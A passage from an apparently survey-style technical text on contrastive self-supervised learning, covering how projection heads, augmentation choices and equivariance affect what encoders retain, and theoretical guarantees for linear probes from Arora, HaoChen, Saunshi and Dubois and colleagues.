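The last three rows of the table are for concatenated representations. The combination of all three encoders was within two points of the Default on recognition and well ahead of it on 300W. Some of the gain came from size alone, since three separately trained Default encoders did almost as well on CelebA. On 300W, the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 seems to come from the mix of invariances. Combining the encoders requires three pretraining runs and makes the representation three times as wide. The added width can also reduce accuracy, as it did on Flowers, where adding the Appearance features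 to the Spatial ones lowered accuracy from 74% to 68%.

### Why the layer before the projection head transfers better

Although its training penalised any sensitivity to colour, the Appearance encoder still predicted the colour of the object in Causal3DIdent with an $R^2$ of 0.56. The projection head may explain this, because the loss applies to the head's output, $q(f(x))$, and not directly to the encoder's output, $f(x)$. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) works out how this affects $f(x)$.

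Let $x_\xi$ be the input after a continuous augmentation of strength $\xi$, such as a rotation by an angle $\xi$. If the head's output is perfectly invariant, $q(f(x_\xi))$ does not change with $\xi$, and the chain rule gives

$$J_q \,\frac{\partial f(x_\xi)}{\partial \xi} = 0,$$

where $J_q$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the head. The vector $\partial f/\partial \xi$ is the direction in which the encoder's output moves as the augmentation gets stronger. The equation holds if the encoder's output does not move at all, or if it moves in a direction that the head flattens. In the flattened case, $f(x)$ still carries information about the augmentation and $q(f(x))$ does not. Chaudhry expresses this through Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an output determines a parameter. The rank of the information about $\xi$ falls by at least the number of independent directions in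 which the augmentations move the encoder's output.

In the world of the four figures, with repainting as the augmentation, the encoder could output $(s, c)$ and the head could pass on only $s$. The loss would be as low as if the encoder had dropped colour, but a probe on the encoder's output could still solve the Colour task.

The theorem assumes that the encoder's output still changes under augmentation, so it doesn't explain why training would leave the head to remove that variation. Chaudhry's measurements suggest that the head removes much of it. In a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the spread among representations of rotated copies of an image was about 22 times smaller after the head than before it, even though the head's output had 2,048 dimensions and the encoder's had 512. A linear probe for the image's class reached 52.3% accuracy before the head and 37.6% after it.

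The loss of accuracy is larger than the argument about augmentations can easily explain, because a picture's class rarely depends on its rotation. The head must have removed or scrambled other information too. Both seem to have happened, since a small neural network used as the probe also lost accuracy, from 55.5% to 43.6%, but its lead over the linear probe grew from 3 points to 6. The form of the head also matters. Chaudhry proves, under assumptions about the optimiser, that a narrow linear head confines the encoder's output to no more dimensions than the head has.

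The projection head only partly protects the encoder from losing information. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, trained linear probes on frozen encoders to identify which of four right-angle rotations had been applied to an image. The probe was 61.1% accurate with ordinary MoCo, but only 43.3% accurate when they added rotation to the augmentations. Guessing would give 25%. Adding rotation also lowered accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 81.0% to 79.4%.

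### Separate spaces for separate invariances

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, LooC, replaces the single projection head with several. If the augmentations are rotation and colour change, LooC makes a query view and three more views of the same image. One shares only the query's rotation, one shares only its colour change, and one shares neither. In the rotation-sensitive head's output space, the query must match only the view with the same rotation, and the other two views count as negatives. A second head does the same for colour, and a third treats all views of the image as equivalent. The encoder's output feeds all three heads, so it must retain information about both rotation and colour.

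With rotation among its augmentations, LooC identified the rotation angle 65.2% of the time, more often than ordinary MoCo trained without rotation, and reached 80.2% accuracy on the ImageNet classes. On iNaturalist, a collection of 1,010 species, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 44.0% when LooC handled both colour and rotation, and to 46.1% with the features of all its heads concatenated. Much of that rise came from the extra augmentations and heads. When every model used colour, rotation and texture changes, MoCo with several heads reached 43.4% and the matching version of LooC reached 45.9%.

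LooC adds little computation, because the extra views pass through a copy of the encoder that needs no gradients. But it requires a head for each augmentation and a list of augmentations fixed in advance. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies the same idea to music, and *InfoNCE* (2024) describes a variant by Zhang and Ma that applies the loss at several depths of the network.

Features that help with new tasks can lower accuracy in new environments. Xiao and colleagues fitted probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones. Adding the texture-sensitive features to the fully invariant ones lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 44.1%, because the probe came to rely on texture, which corruption damages. Adding the rotation-sensitive features instead raised accuracy to 52.6%.

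### Representations that change predictably

LooC makes the encoder record an augmentation without saying how. Equivariance is a stricter requirement. An encoder is equivariant to a family of transformations $T_g$ if

$$f(T_g(x)) = T'_g(f(x)),$$

where $T'_g$ is a fixed transformation of the representation that does not depend on the input. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ changes nothing.

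Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, encourage equivariance with a second loss, for which a small network predicts from the encoder's output which transformation the image has undergone. To find out which transformations to treat this way, they started with SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10 using only crops, then added one other transformation at a time, either as an augmentation or as a prediction target. Horizontal flips and greyscale worked better as augmentations. Right-angle rotations, vertical flips and colour inversion improved the features when used as prediction targets but made them worse when used as augmentations.

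On ImageNet, SimCLR with rotation prediction reached 72.5% linear-probe accuracy, about three points above the original SimCLR. Rotation prediction may account for only part of the difference, because Dangovski and colleagues also used an improved implementation with an extra augmentation. The rotation predictor works on a small crop, which limits the added computation.

Predicting the rotation applied to an image makes the representation record that rotation, but does not guarantee that the representation changes in the same way for every image. It also depends on photographs having a usual way up. An aerial photograph has none, so it looks as natural after rotation as before, and the predictor cannot tell which rotation was applied. Researchers must still choose which transformations to predict, and Dangovski and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may suit only particular tasks.

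Later methods relax some of these requirements. *CIPER* (2023) combines an invariant head with one that predicts the parameters of ordinary augmentations from the difference between two representations. *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2023) trains the encoder so that applying the same augmentation to two different images changes their representations in the same way. *Contrastive Learning Via Equivariant Representation* (2024) extends equivariant training to augmentations of any complexity and reports more efficient training and greater robustness.

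The strictest option is to build equivariance into the architecture. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, does this for a model that predicts the representation of a scene after an action. Rotating the scene multiplies every representation by an orthogonal matrix $\rho$, which preserves lengths. If $F$ is the predicted representation and $E$ the true one, the error after rotation is

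$$\lVert \rho F - \rho E \rVert = \lVert F - E \rVert.$$

An equivariant network's error is the same at every orientation, even if training covered only a few. In a three-dimensional test, an ordinary network's error was 17 times larger at the worst unseen orientation than at the familiar ones, while the equivariant network's error did not change. Training an ordinary network on rotated data reduced that ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

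An equivariant model's error can be constant across orientations without being small. In the same three-dimensional setting, the model's squared error was 43% of the error from predicting that nothing would change. The guarantee of constant error also requires the world to have the symmetry. When Wang broke the symmetry of the simulated world, the equivariant model's error at unseen orientations rose, though it stayed below the ordinary network's.

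### Choosing the invariance for each task

Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2023), in *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision*, leave the choice of invariances until the task is known. Their encoder $h(x; i)$ takes an image $x$ and a vector $i$ with one entry per augmentation, where 1 stands for invariance and 0 for sensitivity. For each training batch, they set $i$ to a random pattern of ones and zeros, apply only the augmentations marked 1 and give $i$ to the encoder. In a ResNet, a second network generates the encoder's weights from $i$. In a vision transformer, $i$ is an extra input token alongside the image.

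For a new task the learned weights stay fixed, and gradient descent on the labelled examples sets both the linear probe $\phi$ and the vector $i$:

$$\min_{i,\,\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(\langle \phi, h(x_j; i)\rangle,\, y_j\big).$$

The chosen vectors are consistent with Ericsson and Gouk's results. Recognition tasks led to stronger invariance, especially to spatial changes, while the landmark and pose tasks led to more moderate invariance.

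With MoCo and a ResNet-50, the average score over ten tasks rose from 67.8 to 72.7. The $R^2$ for landmarks on CelebA rose from 0.61 to 0.82, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.6% to 81.3%. Fine-tuning the whole encoder for the same length of time averaged 71.5. With a vision transformer, fine-tuning did slightly better than the adjustable encoder (74.1 against 73.7). The method's advantage is clearest when labels are scarce. With 5% of the 300W training data, the adjustable transformer reached an $R^2$ of 0.33, against 0.15 for a linear probe on the ordinary encoder and 0.11 for fine-tuning.

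The theory fits this pattern, because choosing $i$ adds very little freedom to overfit. Five on-off switches have 32 settings, and the bound on test error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. For CIFAR-10 the bound is 67%, compared with 78% for an ordinary linear probe. Both guarantees are weak, though better than the 90% error of random guessing among ten classes. For fine-tuning the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The proof covers only on-off settings, but rounding the learned values to on or off changed the results little.

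*In-Context Symmetries* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) selects the invariance with examples instead of gradient steps. The model reads a sequence of triples, each containing an image, the parameters of a transformation and the transformed image, and predicts the representation of the next transformed image. If the triples include the parameters of a rotation, the output becomes sensitive to rotation. Replacing the parameters with zeros makes it invariant, because the model must then match the two images without information about what changed.

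In a retrieval test, the neighbours had the correct angle and arbitrary colour when the context contained rotations, and the correct colour and arbitrary angle when it contained colour changes. The user needs no labels, but must know which transformations the task depends on and be able to apply them. Training was also prone to shortcuts, and Gupta and colleagues added a mask on the context and an auxiliary predictor to counter this.

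### Pairs from natural variation

All these remedies start from hand-designed augmentations, and changing the brightness of every pixel does not reproduce the difference in light between indoor and outdoor scenes. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) instead train on pairs that differ naturally, such as nearby frames of a video. But one input can have several valid partners, as when a car in one frame may turn left or right in the next. Because the encoder cannot predict which way the car will turn, it can lower its loss by discarding the car's direction.

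Their method, AdaSSL, infers a variable $r$ from both members of a pair, for example the direction of the turn, and uses it to adjust the first representation before comparing it with the second. Without a limit, $r$ could copy the whole second representation and leave nothing to learn. The loss therefore includes a penalty on how much $r$ contains:

$$L = L_{\text{SSL}}\big((x, r),\, x^+\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{reg}}(r).$$

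One version penalises the information that $r$ adds beyond what $x$ already predicts, and another penalises the number of non-zero entries in $r$.

On rendered teapots with ten known factors, a linear regression recovered the factors with an $R^2$ of 0.34 after InfoNCE training on augmented pairs, 0.82 after InfoNCE training on natural pairs, and 0.93 with the best version of AdaSSL. Zhang and colleagues measured this on the output of the projection head, where augmentation removes the most information, so 0.34 probably understates how much the encoder kept. In a simulation, they also fitted a regression on one distribution of factors and tested it on a wider one, where the $R^2$ was 0.04 for InfoNCE and 0.66 for AdaSSL.

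The benefit on photographs of faces depended on the augmentations. Zhang and colleagues scored linear probes for facial attributes by $F_1$, which combines precision and recall, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Training | Weak augmentation, encoder | Weak augmentation, head | Strong augmentation, encoder | Strong augmentation, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, augmented pairs | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
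| InfoNCE, natural pairs | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| AdaSSL, natural pairs | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Natural pairs doubled the score under weak augmentation but barely raised it under strong augmentation. The encoder's output scored higher than the head's in every case, as Chaudhry's account would predict. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model the true difference in attributes as $r$, the encoder's score reached 0.68 under both weak and strong augmentation, so the inferred $r$ still misses much of what distinguishes the pairs. When they combined the sparse version with BYOL's loss, it did worse than plain BYOL on natural pairs.

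### Losing features that are reliable

An invariance requirement can also remove features that are stable everywhere. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this over-invariance and studies it in supervised methods such as invariant risk minimization. Suppose horns and hooves both identify a cow in every environment, and every training photograph shows both. A model that uses only the horns fits the training environments as well as one that uses both, and it avoids any penalty for relying on hooves. But it fails on photographs where a fence hides the horns.

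Part of the evidence comes from simulated data with eight reliable and eight unreliable inputs. After training with invariant risk minimization or a related method, the representation responded much less to some of the reliable inputs than to others. This shows that it used the reliable inputs unevenly, but not that doing so caused errors.

The remedy, DivIL, adds a contrastive loss with random augmentations to the invariance penalty and sets some of the contrastive features to zero. The contrastive loss favours features that distinguish individual inputs, which counteracts the tendency to keep as few features as possible. On digits with misleading colours, adding DivIL to invariant risk minimization raised test accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same addition raised accuracy on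 unfamiliar kinds of text from 55.5% to 59.2%. The contrastive loss without the invariance penalty reached 57.1%.

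## How overlapping views group examples, and what the network adds

Contrastive training compares views of the same photograph and is never told which photographs show the same kind of animal, yet a linear probe on the trained encoder can separate dogs from cats. Agreement between views is not enough to explain this, since an encoder can also achieve it by memorising an arbitrary output for each photograph. *Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that if no two photographs share a view, such an encoder minimises InfoNCE when its outputs are random points spread evenly over a sphere. But with $K$ equally common classes and many photographs, a linear probe on it has an accuracy barely above $1/K$. Guaranteeing good probe accuracy therefore requires an assumption that links different photographs of the same class, and researchers have proposed progressively weaker assumptions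 of this kind.

### Positive pairs from a hidden class

The simplest assumption is that a positive pair already consists of two different members of a class. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, model training this way. To make a positive pair, one draws a latent class at random, such as "dog", and then draws $x$ and $x^+$ independently from that class. The negative $x^-$ comes from a second latent class, drawn separately, which may turn out to be the same one. The loss for one negative is

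$$\ell\big(f(x)^\top (f(x^+) - f(x^-))\big), \qquad \ell(v) = \log_2(1 + e^{-v}),$$

which equals 1 when the encoder gives no help. A downstream task is to tell two of the latent classes apart, and the probe compares an example with the average representation of each class. Let $L_{un}$ be the average training loss, $L_{sup}$ the probe's average loss over pairs of different classes, and $\tau$ the chance that two draws give the same class. With unlimited data, every encoder satisfies

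$$L_{sup}(f) \le \frac{L_{un}(f) - \tau}{1 - \tau}.$$

The proof replaces the random examples $x^+$ and $x^-$ with the averages of their classes, which cannot raise the average loss because $\ell$ is convex. In a fraction $\tau$ of cases the two classes are the same, so the averages cancel and the loss is 1. The remaining cases give $L_{sup}$, and rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

Suppose the latent classes of the four figures are circles and squares, so that $\tau = 0.5$. An encoder that outputs only shape, $s$, has a training loss of 0.59 and a bound of 0.18, which equals the probe's loss. An encoder that outputs $(s, c)$ has a training loss of 0.83 and a bound of 0.66, although the probe's loss is still 0.18. The second bound is loose because half the negatives come from the same class as the positive pair, and including colour gives members of a class different representations.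 Arora and colleagues call this class collision, and they bound its effect by the spread of the representation within each class.

The weak point is the assumption that two views of an example are independent given its latent class. Two crops of one photograph share a particular dog, lawn and camera, so they resemble each other far more than two random pictures of dogs do. Wang and colleagues remark that if the assumption did hold, unlabelled pairs would be as informative as labels, and there would be little left to explain. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption for fine-grained classes, such as one specific type of car. Finer classes make the assumption easier to believe, but they also weaken the guarantee, which covers only tasks made of the latent classes. If every photograph were its own class, the assumption would be true, but the theorem would cover only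 the task of telling photographs apart.

### Predicting one part of an input from another

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, study pretext tasks that reconstruct something, such as the colours of a greyscale photograph. Call the visible part $X_1$, the part to predict $X_2$ and the downstream label $Y$. The assumption is conditional independence: once the label is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. The best prediction of $X_2$, which serves as the representation, is then

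$$\psi(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1 = x_1] = \sum_y \Pr(Y = y \mid x_1)\; \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid Y = y].$$

The prediction is an average of the typical targets for each label, weighted by the label's probability. Suppose the labels are desert, forest and sea, with typical colours of yellow, green and blue, or $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ in RGB. For a greyscale picture that is a desert with probability 0.7, a forest with probability 0.2 and a sea with probability 0.1, the best predicted colour is $(0.7, 0.9, 0.1)$. A linear probe can recover all three probabilities from this colour, because red equals the probability of desert, green minus red equals that of forest, and blue equals that of sea. Pretraining used no labels, but the network could only predict the colour well by inferring the label first.

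This requires the typical targets to be linearly independent. If a fourth label, "lake", were also blue, no probe could separate lakes from seas. When the targets are independent, the number of labelled examples the probe needs depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the picture.

Lee and colleagues say that exact conditional independence rarely holds in practice, so their main theorem allows hidden variables in addition to the label. For example, knowing that a picture shows a building is not enough to fill in the building's missing front, but also knowing the architectural style and the positions of the windows may be nearly enough. Their error bound grows in proportion to the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$ that remains after accounting for the label and the hidden variables.

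*Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (2020), by Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu, makes a similar assumption for contrastive learning. It asks that the two views be redundant, so that either one predicts the label nearly as well as both together. Linear probes are then nearly optimal, provided that some hidden variable $h$ makes the views independent and that the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid h)\,p(x^+ \mid h)}{p(x)\,p(x^+)}$$

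does not vary too much.

For ordinary augmentations, the only obvious choice of $h$ is the original photograph. With $N$ equally likely photographs that share no views, the ratio is $N^2$ for every positive pair. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, conclude that the theorem would then require a huge, perhaps infinite, number of output coordinates. They raise a related objection to reconstruction, that when the two views are nearly identical, the best prediction of one is roughly a copy of the other, which does not group examples.

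### Chains of overlapping views

HaoChen and colleagues drop the independence assumption. Two photographs of French bulldogs may look nothing alike, but a long series of other bulldog photographs can connect them, each similar to the next. They formalize this with the population augmentation graph, whose nodes are all possible views of all possible photographs. The weight of the edge between two views is the probability that they come up together as a positive pair.

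A small graph shows how a chain ties a class together. Suppose there are six photographs and each yields two possible crops, with equal probability:

| Photograph | Possible crops |
|---|---|
| Dog 1 | nose, floppy ear |
| Dog 2 | floppy ear, collar |
| Dog 3 | collar, wagging tail |
| Cat 1 | whiskers, green eye |
| Cat 2 | green eye, paw |
| Cat 3 | paw, striped tail |

Dogs 1 and 3 share no crop, but dog 2 shares one with each. Agreement on dog 1 forces the nose and the ear to have the same representation. Agreement on dog 2 does the same for the ear and the collar, and agreement on dog 3 for the collar and the wagging tail, so all four dog crops have the same representation. By the same reasoning, the cat crops all share another representation, and the part of the loss that prevents collapse pushes the two apart. Without dog 2, agreement would no longer link dogs 1 and 3, and an encoder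 could place dog 3 as far from dog 1 as from the cats.

The guarantee depends on two properties of the graph. The first, $\alpha$, is the error of the best classifier that sees only one view. It is 0 in the table. If cat 3 wore the dogs' collar, so that its crops were the paw and the collar, $\alpha$ would be $1/12$, because a quarter of all crops would show the collar and a third of those would come from a cat. The second property, $\rho_i$, measures how hard it is to cut the graph into $i$ parts. Each part has some share of its edge weight leading outside it, and $\rho_i$ is the largest of these shares, for the division that makes that largest share as small as possible. In the table, $\rho_2 = 0$ because dogs and cats are already separate. Making a third part requires breaking a chain, and the best break, in the middle, cuts a sixth of the weight on each side, so $\rho_3 = 1/6$.

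HaoChen and colleagues train with the spectral contrastive loss,

$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\big)^2\right].$$

Let $w_{xx'}$ be the weight of an edge and $w_x$ the total weight at a node. Up to a constant, the loss equals

$$\sum_{x,x'} \left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}} - \sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}\; f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2,$$

as one can check by expanding the square. Minimising it is therefore the classical problem of approximating a matrix by one of rank $k$, where $k$ is the number of output coordinates. The solution is, up to a linear map, the top $k$ eigenvectors of the graph's normalised matrix, which correspond to the top eigenfunctions of the two-view operator.

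For a task with $r$ classes and $k \ge 2r$, the error of the best linear probe is at most of order $\alpha/\rho_{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof treats the labels as a function on the graph. Positive pairs rarely have different labels, so this function changes along few edges, and $\alpha$ limits the change. Any part of the function outside the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors must change at a rate of at least $\lambda_{k+1} = 1 - \gamma_{k+1}$, where $\gamma_{k+1}$ is the next eigenvalue. A linear probe misses that part, and its mean squared size is therefore at most about $\alpha/\lambda_{k+1}$. For example, if $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\lambda_{k+1} = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.01. A standard inequality from graph theory then gives a lower bound on $\lambda_{k+1}$ in terms of $\rho$.

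A class may consist of several disconnected clusters, such as breeds of dog, as long as $k$ exceeds twice the number of clusters in the graph. HaoChen and colleagues also prove that the error is small for smoothly warped Gaussian clusters even when the augmentation adds noise much smaller than the clusters, because many short steps can still connect a whole cluster. In their 2021 tests, a linear probe on representations trained with the loss reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90.6% for SimCLR. On ImageNet, after a short training run, it reached 67.0%, against 66.5% for SimCLR and 68.1% for SimSiam.

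### Overlap under the usual loss

Wang and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for InfoNCE, starting from the observation that aggressive crops of two different cars may both show little more than a wheel. They assume that augmentations never change the class and compare the InfoNCE loss with the cross-entropy loss of a probe built from the class averages. With $M$ negatives and $K$ classes,

$$L_{\text{probe}} + \log(M/K) \;\le\; L_{\text{NCE}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid y)} + O(M^{-1/2}),$$

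and a similar lower bound holds. The variance within classes is what separates a useful encoder from the one with random points on a sphere. If shared views link all the photographs of a class and training reaches perfect agreement, the variance is zero. The two bounds then meet as $M$ grows, whereas in the analysis of Arora and colleagues more negatives could loosen the guarantee. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, extend this work and add the tightest bounds for the case of conditional independence.

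The theory also predicts that augmentation can be too weak to link a class or so strong that it links different classes. In simulations with points on a sphere, classes were mixed together without augmentation, separated at moderate strength and mixed again when it was very strong. For real images, Wang and colleagues measure how often the nearest neighbour of a view, in the encoder's output, comes from a different photograph. They compute this confusion rate before and after training and take the ratio

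$$\frac{1 - \text{confusion after training}}{1 - \text{confusion before training}}.$$

If confusion falls from 60% to 10%, the ratio is 2.25. The ratio can be computed without labels. It rose and fell with probe accuracy as the augmentation strength varied on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, for both SimCLR and BYOL.

This measure is useful for choosing augmentations, but it is indirect evidence for overlap. An untrained network can map two different views close together, so the result depends on the network as well as the views. The literal assumption that training images share views is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues require such links between training images, but HaoChen and colleagues say that two images in a dataset almost never share a view, so the graph of the dataset has almost no edges. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) raises the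 same difficulty, especially for methods that draw only two views per image.

HaoChen and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing all possible photographs. But training uses only the dataset, so the network has to extend the links to photographs outside it. Their finite-data theorem therefore assumes that the network comes from a class of limited complexity that still contains a minimiser of the loss, and assumes nothing else about the network.

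### When views do not overlap

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that this account leaves out an essential factor, inductive bias. This is the tendency of a network or training procedure to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. In their constructed example, inputs have 50 coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the first ten. The augmentation multiplies the other 40 by a random number between 0 and 1, which seems to mark them as irrelevant. But their signs survive, so one can recover the original input from any view, and different inputs never share a view.

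| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Two encoders thus reach the lowest possible loss, but the probe on one is perfect and the probe on the other is useless. The linear encoder has the worst loss of all but nearly perfect accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points with almost no change in loss.

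Saunshi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever views of different inputs never coincide. For any encoder, replacing the representations of all views of an input with their average cannot raise the loss. Shuffling these averages among the inputs then leaves the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the collection of representations, but can destroy any relation to the labels. With 50,000 inputs and 128 output coordinates, linear probes can produce fewer than $2^{1300}$ different labellings, while there are more than $2^{49{,}900}$ ways to split the inputs into two equal classes. Some shuffle therefore leaves the predictions of every linear probe far from the true labels. So any guarantee based only on the augmentations, the value of the loss and the number of coordinates must allow an error close to 50%.

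The bound of HaoChen and colleagues is weak when views of different inputs overlap only slightly. If a classifier can identify which input a view came from with error $\tau$, then $\lambda_{k+1}$ in the bound is at most about $2\tau$ when $k$ is much smaller than the number of inputs. Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class a new view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. With $\tau = 0.005$, $\lambda_{k+1}$ is at most about 0.01, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 10% only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001.

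That experiment does not quite refute the theory of HaoChen and colleagues, which concerns all possible photographs. A view that clearly comes from one image in a set of 5,000 might have many possible sources among billions. But nobody can observe the full population, so the overlap the theory needs is hard to check.

Other experiments do not depend on how much views overlap. Saunshi and colleagues found that a ResNet, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) behaved much alike on CIFAR-10 with the full set of SimCLR augmentations, but differed more without cropping and flipping. They then replaced 16 pixels of every view with a code that identified the original image, so views of different images could not overlap. The transformer and the mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their probes did little better than chance. The ResNet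 did not use the code, and its probe did well. All these measurements used unseen images, so overfitting does not explain them.

Saunshi and colleagues also trained a slightly modified ResNet with the full set of augmentations while subtracting from each representation the average of its class. The loss became small, but the probe did badly. Ordinary training has no labels, so it would not subtract class averages, but the result shows that a representation can be poor even when the loss is low and the augmentations are standard.

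On news articles with four topics, a simple model that averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy under every augmentation tested. A transformer failed when the augmentation deleted 30% of the words, even though its loss was very low. A transformer and a recurrent network both failed when each view was either the first or the second half of an article, but both did well when a view could also be the whole article. No theory based on overlap predicts this improvement, because adding unaltered articles can only make overlap less likely.

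### Limiting what the encoder can express

Linear encoders succeed in the constructed example because they cannot take the sign of a number. Each of the 40 shrunken coordinates has a correlation of 0.75 between its values on two views, while each of the first ten has a correlation of 1, so the ten relevant coordinates are the most stable linear functions. A nonlinear encoder can use the sign of any coordinate, which is the same on both views, so the relevant coordinates are no longer more stable than the rest. Saunshi and colleagues use the difference in linear stability to prove that, if the label is the first coordinate, the probe's error on a linear encoder is at most 320 times the amount by which the encoder's spectral loss exceeds that of the best linear encoder. The best linear encoder therefore has no error.

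HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, generalise the idea to nonlinear networks. They call clusters "minimal implementable" if some encoder in the class can assign each cluster its own coordinate but none can split a cluster into well-separated pieces. In the graph of dogs and cats without dog 2, the dogs form two disconnected groups, but these still count as one cluster if no encoder in the class can separate them.

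To measure how well a function $g$ splits a cluster, HaoChen and Ma divide its average squared difference between positive pairs by its average squared difference between random members of the cluster. Let $\beta$ be the smallest value that any function in the class achieves, $\alpha$ now the chance that a positive pair straddles two clusters, and $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ the shares of the smallest and largest clusters. If the encoder has exactly as many coordinates as there are clusters and the label is constant on each cluster, the mean squared error of the best linear probe is at most

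$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \cdot \frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min} - \alpha}.$$

For ten equal clusters with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this is 0.056. If the class contains every function, $\beta$ is large only when the views connect each cluster, and the result becomes a special case of the earlier theory.

A more general theorem replaces clusters with eigenfunctions that the network can express. In a variant of the example with 50 coordinates, where the label is one of the ten stable ones, a linear encoder needs only ten output coordinates. An unrestricted encoder can minimise the loss and still fail with as many as $2^{49}$ output coordinates. If the label can be any function of the ten stable coordinates, a one-layer ReLU network with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ outputs is enough, while unrestricted encoders can fail with up to $2^{40}$ outputs. A more expressive network makes more tasks solvable by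 a linear probe, but it needs a larger representation and so more labelled examples.

HaoChen and Ma also report that a ResNet-18 can implement only a small number of clusters on CIFAR-10, as the theory requires. But the theorem requires the number of output coordinates to match the number of clusters, because spare coordinates might hold the wrong features and displace the right ones, and nobody knows the number of clusters in advance. The theorem also describes the best encoder in a class rather than the one that training finds, so it cannot explain why weight decay changed the accuracy of the same two-layer network from 74.1% to 89.5%.

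*The SSL Interplay* (Cabannes, Kiani and colleagues, 2023) also analyses augmentations and inductive bias together. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) shows that the augmentations that lead training to a chosen representation depend heavily on the network and differ visibly between architectures. Advice about good augmentations may therefore not carry over from one architecture to another.

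*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recovering hidden factors up to a rotation. When the positive pairs are not diverse enough, many encoders that distort the factors reach the same minimum contrastive loss as one that preserves their geometry. In its experiments, more data did not help. Recovery required structural constraints on the encoder, which supports Saunshi and colleagues' argument that the architecture has to exclude bad solutions when the views leave several open.

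## What a representation must satisfy for every linear probe

Several encoders can reach the same loss and still differ widely in how useful they are to a probe. Dubois and colleagues therefore fix a family of tasks and a probe class, work out exactly which encoders are best for them, and only then look for a loss that leads to such encoders. For linear probes, they find a necessary and sufficient condition for an encoder to be best.

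### Equivalence classes and the tasks they allow

Two inputs are equivalent, written $x \sim x'$, if every downstream task should give them the same label. The number of equivalence classes is $K$. In the world of the four figures, if no augmentation alters a figure, each figure is its own class and $K = 4$. If the augmentation repaints figures at random, the red and blue circles are equivalent, as are the red and blue squares, so $K = 2$.

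A maximal invariant is a function $M$ that names the equivalence class of each input:

$$M(x) = M(x') \iff x \sim x'.$$

$M$ gives equivalent inputs the same value and inputs from different equivalence classes different values, which rules out a constant function. If a task's label is the same throughout each class, a table with one label per value of $M$ solves the task. $M(x)$ therefore holds all the information needed for such tasks and nothing else.

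The family $T$ contains every task of this kind, with two to $K$ labels and any distribution of inputs. It includes $2^K$ yes-or-no labellings, or 16 for the plain figures and four for the repainted ones. As in the first section, a population-optimal encoder allows an error-free probe for every task in $T$. A sample-optimal encoder does too, and it also minimises the worst-case error of fitted probes for every number of labels.

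### The theorem and its three conditions

Dubois and colleagues prove that an encoder $f$ is sample optimal for linear probes if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Predictability:** a linear classifier can work out the class $M(x)$ from $f(x)$.
- **Invariance:** equivalent inputs have the same representation.
- **Dimension:** the representations span at least $K - 1$ dimensions.

Predictability is needed because predicting an input's equivalence class is one of the tasks in $T$. If the probe could be any function, an encoder would be population optimal exactly when some function recovers $M(x)$ from its output. A linear probe may be unable to use that information, so the dimension matters.

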